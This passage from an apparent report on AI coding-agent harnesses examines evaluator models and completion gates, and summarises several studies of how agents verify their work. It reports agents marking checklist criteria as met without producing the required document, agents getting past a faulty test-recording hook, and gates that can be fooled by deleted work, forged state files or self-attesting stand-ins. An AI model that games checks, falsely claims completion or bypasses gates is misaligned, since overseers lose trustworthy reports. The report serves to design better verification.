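The post doesn't give the evaluator's error rates before or after tuning, so this remains one developer's judgement. Rajasekaran also tuned the prompt until the evaluator agreed with him on his own projects, and it might need further tuning for other people's. Agreement was hard to reach on matters of taste. In earlier experiments with web design, the evaluator's scores generally rose with each round before levelling off, yet he regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

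An evaluator can also be too strict and reject sound work, and the generator may then spend hours changing code that already met the contract. The post mentions no such cases, but it also doesn't report how many rejections were wrong.

### What Opus 4.6 made unnecessary

Rajasekaran then tried to make the harness cheaper. When he cut many parts at once, the results got worse and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered, so he began removing them one at a time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 during this work.

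With Opus 4.6, he removed the sprints because the new model could work coherently without them. The evaluator now graded the app at the end of the build instead of after every sprint. This presumably also ended the contract for each sprint, though he doesn't discuss this in the post.

He kept the planner because without it the generator started building too soon and produced an app with fewer features. He also kept the evaluator. He found that it still helped with tasks at the edge of Opus 4.6's abilities, but was now an unnecessary expense on tasks the model could do reliably alone.

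Other developers have found that the best harness depends on the model. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, divides long projects among planners, workers and judges, and the judges decide when an iteration is finished. According to Osmani, Cursor found a GPT model better than Claude Opus for long autonomous work because Opus tended to stop early and take shortcuts.

### A record button that didn't record

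Rajasekaran tested the simpler harness by asking it to build a browser-based digital audio workstation, a program for recording and mixing music. The run took about four hours and cost $124. The generator worked for more than two hours without sprints and tested the app's built-in AI agent before handing its work to the evaluator.

The evaluator praised the design but found that several central features were display-only. For example, users couldn't move audio clips along the timeline, and the instruments had no control panels. After the generator made changes, the evaluator found that audio recording was "still stub-only", because the button switched on and off but the app captured no sound from the microphone.

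This is stronger evidence that the evaluator helps than the game-maker comparison, though it also comes from a single run. The evaluator found core features missing from the same app the generator had handed over, so differences in planning or budget can't explain the result. A basic agent loop would have ended at that first handover. The word "still" also suggests that the recording problem remained after an earlier round of feedback.

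The final app had a working arrangement view, mixer and playback controls, and Rajasekaran used it to make a short piece of music. But the post doesn't report whether recording ever worked. According to the post, the evaluator was also less useful for judging how the music sounded because Claude can't hear.

A simple calculation shows when such a check is worth its price. Let p be the chance that the agent hands over unfinished work as complete, c the share of those cases that the evaluator catches, L the cost of accepting one by mistake and k the cost of the evaluation. Ignoring the cost of repairs and wrong rejections, the evaluation pays for itself when:

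p × c × L > k

In Multi-step SWE, 26% of the work that Claude Opus 5.5 reported as complete without naming a problem had failed. If we assume that an evaluator catches 80% of those failures and costs $20 per use, it is worth using whenever a missed failure costs more than about $96. If only 2% of such work failed, that threshold would rise to $1,250. Rajasekaran's experience with Opus 4.6 fits this pattern, but his post doesn't give an actual catch rate or cost per use to replace the assumed ones.

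## Completion gates that demand evidence

A completion gate is a check that the harness runs when the agent tries to stop, and it can send the agent back to work. The evaluator models in the previous section are one kind, and another kind requires evidence, such as the output of a test run. How much the evidence helps depends on who produces it and whether anything outside the agent reads it.

### Eight messages for an agent that tries to stop

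Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested a very simple gate. When the agent ended a turn without calling a tool, the harness sent it one message, then accepted its next attempt to stop. The messages made three kinds of demand:

- *Inspect* told the agent to re-read every change and look for mistakes, missed requirements and edge cases.
- *Run* told it to run what it had changed the way a user or test would, and to read the real output and exit code. One wording added that an agent that couldn't run its work should call it "unverified".
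- *Reject* told it that an automated verification pass had found the task "NOT complete" and that it had to keep working. The harness had run no such pass, and agents with correct work got the same message.

The sender varied too. Some messages were labeled as automated, some arrived as system messages, and some looked like the user's own words. Two "early" versions could also be sent once 80% of the time limit had passed, if the agent hadn't yet tried to stop.

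Seven coding models from Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax each had three attempts at 31 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and about 30 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Automatic graders scored the results. When they received no message, the agents solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

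| Demand | Sender | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | labelled as automated | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Run | labelled as automated | +2.6 | −0.5 |
| Run | system | +4.5 | +1.5 |
| Run | user | +4.1 | −0.3 |
| Run, early | user | +4.8 | +4.1 |
| Reject | labelled as automated | +4.0 | +5.3 |
| Reject | user | +2.1 | +4.1 |
| Reject, early | user | +6.0 | +6.2 |

Each condition had at most about 650 runs per benchmark, so these averages have a standard error of nearly three points if the runs are independent. Differences of two or three points between individual messages could therefore easily be due to chance. The sender made no consistent difference.

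Timing had a more consistent effect. The early version did better in all four comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.4 points. One reason may be that many agents never reached the ordinary gate. With the user's rejection message, only 52% of Kimi-K2.7-Code's Terminal-Bench runs and 57% of DeepSeek V4-Pro's reached it. DeepSeek V4-Pro gained 3.6 points from the ordinary rejection and 17.9 from the early one.

### More work or better evidence?

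On Terminal-Bench, telling the agent to run its work and falsely telling it that the task was incomplete each raised success by about four points on average. On SWE-bench, the false rejection raised success by about five points, while telling the agent to run its work raised it by only about one. The false rejection therefore did at least as well as the request for evidence on both benchmarks.

The extra work may explain this. After the user rejected the work, the median Terminal-Bench run continued for another 12 to 19 steps, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 8 when the user asked the agent to run the work and 4 to 6 when the user asked it to inspect the work. In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern for dates on lines containing an IP address. Its pattern had passed the agent's own checks before the user rejected it. The agent wrote 26 more tests, which all passed,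 and then tried a date placed before the address. The pattern missed that date, and the agent fixed the fault and passed the task.

The three rejection messages raised the cost of a run by 60 to 76% on Terminal-Bench and by 48 to 56% on SWE-bench. The early request to run the work raised it by only 13% and 20%, respectively. On Terminal-Bench, the cost per solved task (cost divided by success rate) rose by about 4% with the early request and by at least 44% with the early rejection.

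The demand to re-read the changes barely helped on either benchmark, which fits the finding from BOBA that models do little better than guessing when they review finished code. Some models also did worse with a gate. Six of the eight messages lowered Kimi's success rate on Terminal-Bench. In one run, Kimi had set up a server that published two branches of a code repository. After the early request, it tested the server by pushing content to both branches, left that content in place and failed the task.

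An agent asked for evidence can also check the wrong thing. In a related condition, where the messages came while the agent was still working, Kimi had to fix a document's line breaks using only permitted synonyms. It confirmed that the document compiled without warnings, but had made substitutions the task didn't allow.

Zhang and colleagues recommend against asking an agent to check its own work when it finishes. A standing instruction in the system prompt to run the work raised scores by 3.3 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.9 on SWE-bench. Cost rose by 8% on Terminal-Bench and fell by 6% on SWE-bench.

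A separate critic did better still. It was Qwen3.7-Plus, a cheaper model that started with a fresh context. It could run its own checks on the agent's work but was told not to change it. If it objected, its findings went back to the agent for one round of repairs. Four versions of this review raised Terminal-Bench scores by 5.9 to 9.5 points at 13 to 25% more cost, and SWE-bench scores by 3.9 to 6.6 points at no more than 4% more cost. On the date-pattern task, the critic found the same fault the agent had found in the rejected run and gave the agent a line of text that made the pattern fail.

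These gains may all be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose tasks partly by how agents had done on them without a gate. If the same runs also served as the baseline for SWE-bench, agents would tend to do better the second time on tasks they had failed by bad luck, even without a gate. The graders scored the work rather than the closing reports, so the results don't show how many false completion claims the messages prevented.

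### A criterion marked as met without its document

A harness can also require the agent to meet a list of criteria before moving on. *IACDM* (Moreira, 2026) describes a method that takes a software project through eight phases, from understanding the problem to a final review. A program outside the model controls whether the project may enter the next phase. In early versions, this program checked only that the agent had marked each criterion as met.

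One phase requires a coverage matrix, a table showing which parts of the design the agent has criticised and from which angles, such as security or performance. In the project records that Moreira recovered, agents had marked this criterion as met throughout, but the matrix was almost entirely absent. The agents had not bypassed the gate, since the program never checked whether the matrix existed. The pass marks in Anthropic's feature list have the same weakness, because the building agent also sets them itself.

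Moreira doesn't report how many matrices were missing, and withdrew a separate analysis of 27 early records because the software had several faults at the time. The case is therefore good evidence that a completed checklist can be false, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

The revised program has two stricter kinds of criterion. An artifact criterion names a file, and the program does not continue until that file exists and has more than trivial content. A witness criterion requires a separate process to have detected an event. For the criterion that tests pass, a hook monitors the test runs and records a successful one in a field that the agent has no tool to write.

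In the hotel project, an agent would have to run the tests where the hook could record the result. Writing "all tests pass" in its notes would no longer satisfy the gate. The agent could still get through with a weak test suite, because the hook records only that the tests passed.

Moreira acknowledges that the witness criterion can be forged. An agent with file system access could edit the program's state file, or write a document with no real substance to meet an artifact criterion. Moreira claims only that doing the work is now the easiest way to pass the gate, whereas before an agent only had to mark the work complete.

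### When the gate refuses finished work

The witness criterion soon had the opposite problem. In an experiment with twelve new projects, the hook failed to register successful test runs in four. Sometimes it couldn't interpret the test program's output, for example because a setting had suppressed the summary line. Other times it never ran, and Moreira couldn't determine why.

In all four projects, the agent got past the gate by giving the hook the output of a real test run, and disclosed this. The hook would also have accepted invented output, because it took any input in the right format and didn't record where it came from.

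In all four projects, the checklist entry for passing tests gave the correct result but left out the gate's failure. An auditor who read only the checklist would have concluded that the gate had worked in all twelve projects. The agents described what had gone wrong, and their workarounds, in the running log.

A gate that wrongly refuses finished work gives even an honest agent a reason to work around it. The hook made this worse because it treated "no test run observed" the same as "tests observed and failed". An agent whose tests had passed couldn't tell from the refusal that the gate was at fault.

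Having no enforcement seems to have been worse. The GitHub Copilot version of the software had no hooks, because Copilot didn't support them at the time. The model reported that it had met the criteria and completed the phases, and the software could not independently check those claims. Moreira withdrew that version in May 2026, but ran no controlled comparison with the others.

### Three possible answers

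*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) sets out a theory of gates that addresses this confusion. Its harness runs the agent, then a gate, and repeats until the gate accepts the work or the budget runs out. The gate never reads the agent's account of its work, and the gate's code and reference data are in files that the agent may not change. The harness scans the workspace after every turn and ends the run if a protected file has changed.

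Their gate can return three answers:

| Answer | Meaning | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | the gate read the work and the condition holds | records completion |
| Reject | the work is missing, malformed or fails the condition | sends the agent back, if budget remains |
| Cannot tell | the gate itself is unable to judge | stops and reports an error |

The last two are difficult to tell apart because they can produce the same error message. If the hotel agent must produce a file of room prices and the gate can't read it because of a misplaced bracket, the gate must reject the work so that the agent can try again. If the unreadable file is instead the gate's own list of correct prices, another attempt can't help, because the agent isn't allowed to change that list.

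Bhardwaj and colleagues resolve this by considering who is responsible for the problem. The gate may return "cannot tell" only if someone called it incorrectly or one of its protected files is missing or unreadable. Any problem with a file the agent had to produce counts against the work. The developer declares the protected files before the run, so the harness doesn't have to infer them after a failure.

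A gate that returns "cannot tell" has found no evidence that the work is correct, so that result must not count as a pass. Otherwise, a crash in the gate would be enough to mark the project complete. Counting the result as an ordinary rejection is safer, but it wastes attempts on a fault that the agent can't fix.

A "cannot tell" result can also distort measurements of a gate. Before the researchers adopted the ownership rule, 24 of their own gates returned "cannot tell" when the agent's file was empty or malformed. In a test with 233 altered pieces of work, 84 received this result. The error rate looked perfect because it excluded these hard cases.

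An agent that uses up its budget ends the run with the status "halt", not "done". The harness also reserves part of the time budget so that an agent that hits the limit can still write a handoff.

### Wrong acceptance and wrong refusal

A gate can make two kinds of error, and Bhardwaj and colleagues define a rate for each:

α = P(gate passes | work is defective)

β = P(gate rejects | work is correct)

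Both rates are necessary, because a gate can achieve a perfect α by rejecting everything or a perfect β by accepting everything. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, agents received a rejection message the first time they tried to stop and were allowed to stop the second time, whether or not their work was correct. Much of the message's cost came from making agents with correct work continue too.

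To measure α and β, Bhardwaj and colleagues altered finished work that their gates had accepted, making some of it defective and leaving the rest correct. A program made most of the changes without access to the gates' code, and five AI agents that saw only the task and the finished work wrote another 38. Hiding the gates' code matters because a developer who invents test defects tends to think of the ones the gate already catches.

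The first measurements exposed 47 faults in gates that had already passed review. After repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 defective pieces of work, which puts α below about 1.8%, and rejected none of 62 correct ones, which puts β below about 5.8%. But the researchers had used the same defects to guide the repairs. When they tested the same gates on a new family of defects, α was 23.3%.

As an illustration, take the agents in Multi-step SWE, which produced 594 clean reports per 1,000 steps, 338 of them on failed work. Suppose a gate with an α of 23.3% and a β of 5% checks each of these claims. It would give these results:

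| | Gate accepts | Gate rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work failed | 79 | 259 | 338 |
| Work passed | 243 | 13 | 256 |
| Total | 322 | 272 | 594 |

P(failed | accepted) = 79 / 322 ≈ 24%

Before the gate, 57% of the clean reports were on failed work. The gate more than halves that share, even though it misses almost a quarter of the failures. It also rejects correct work 13 times, and each rejection requires another attempt and might lead the agent to break something.

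Repeated attempts weaken this protection. If an agent never fixes the problem but submits a new defective version each time, the chance that the gate accepts one of k versions is:

P(wrong acceptance within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

With five attempts, this comes to 73%, so the gate would eventually accept about 248 of the 338 failures, along with nearly all the correct work. Of the accepted work, 49% would be defective, only slightly less than the original 57%.

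This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes the agent learns nothing from a rejection and each new version has the same independent chance of passing the gate. But a fixed test returns the same result every time for unchanged work, and a useful error message helps the agent repair the fault. The calculation still shows why a harness should give the agent a specific reason for a rejection instead of just another attempt.

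### How a gate goes hollow

The 47 faults included gates that an agent could satisfy by deleting its work, which Bhardwaj and colleagues call vacuous. In one accounting task, the agent had to correct a set of transactions, and the gate checked that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions. The prompt prohibited deleting transactions, but the gate didn't check for deletions. The repaired gate holds the original transaction numbers and rejects the work if any are missing.

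A gate that checks whether every entry in the hotel site's feature list passes would also accept an empty list, unless it compared the list with its own protected copy of the twelve feature names.

A sound test can also become vacuous when the code changes. Suppose a test fetches all bookings from the hotel's calendar and checks that each has a valid date. Later, an agent changes how the site stores bookings, and the calendar returns an empty list. The test passes because it has nothing to check. Its code hasn't changed, and the log shows the same result as when the test worked.

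Bhardwaj and colleagues found 14 tests with this weakness in their own software. Three were security checks that still passed after the researchers disabled the step that registers the tools. In one project Moreira examined, 62 tests passed even though a safeguard in the program could never take effect. The fault became apparent when someone deliberately disabled the safeguard and only two tests failed, compared with 14 after a different change.

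Deliberately breaking the code in this way is a practical test of a gate. If the gate still passes the broken code, it isn't checking what its name suggests. A harness would need to repeat the test after major changes, because an old result is weak evidence that the gate still works on the new code.

Code can also stop following decisions the agent made earlier. Moreira found four cases in the twelve projects where the finished program contradicted something the agent had recorded as settled during design. In one, a type of inefficiency that the design had eliminated reappeared in three places. All four were found by chance, through tests or errors that concerned something else. Each decision was still on record, but no test checked that the code followed it.

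A gate can also fail because the thing it judges supplies the answer, which Bhardwaj and colleagues call self-attestation. One of their installers passed a test that used a stand-in for the computer's own software, and the stand-in always reported a successful installation. Many real systems would have refused the installation. A coding agent that writes its own tests can create the same problem by including a stand-in that matches its code.

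### Gates across compaction and resets

None of these experiments compared a gate's performance with and without a compaction or context reset. Zhang and colleagues studied single tasks. Each of the twelve projects in Moreira's experiment took one working session, and the median session lasted 3.3 hours.

Evidence-based gates may survive a compaction better than requests to the agent. A request to check the work depends on what the agent can still find in its context, but a gate that runs the tests itself doesn't depend on the summary. The critics in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues also did well with only the task and the changed code. On Terminal-Bench, they gained 5.9 and 6.9 points without the agent's history and 8.4 and 9.5 with it. On SWE-bench, the history brought no clear benefit.

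A stored test result is less robust because, as with the structured notes in *Handoff Debt*, the next session can rely on it only if the tests ran after the last edit.

The nearest experiment concerns a restart of the harness, not of the agent. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit how often a failure late in a project can send the work back to an earlier stage. Their harness reads the number of rounds already used from a log on disk. When they removed this safeguard, the run kept sending work back without end. A count held only in memory would reset to zero after a restart, so the limit would no longer hold.

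Context resets alone don't verify completion either. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a harness, released by DeepSeek in August 2026, that pursues one fixed goal through a series of workers, each starting without the previous one's history. According to its documentation, the harness relies on the worker's own declaration that the project is finished, and an independent evaluator is left for later.
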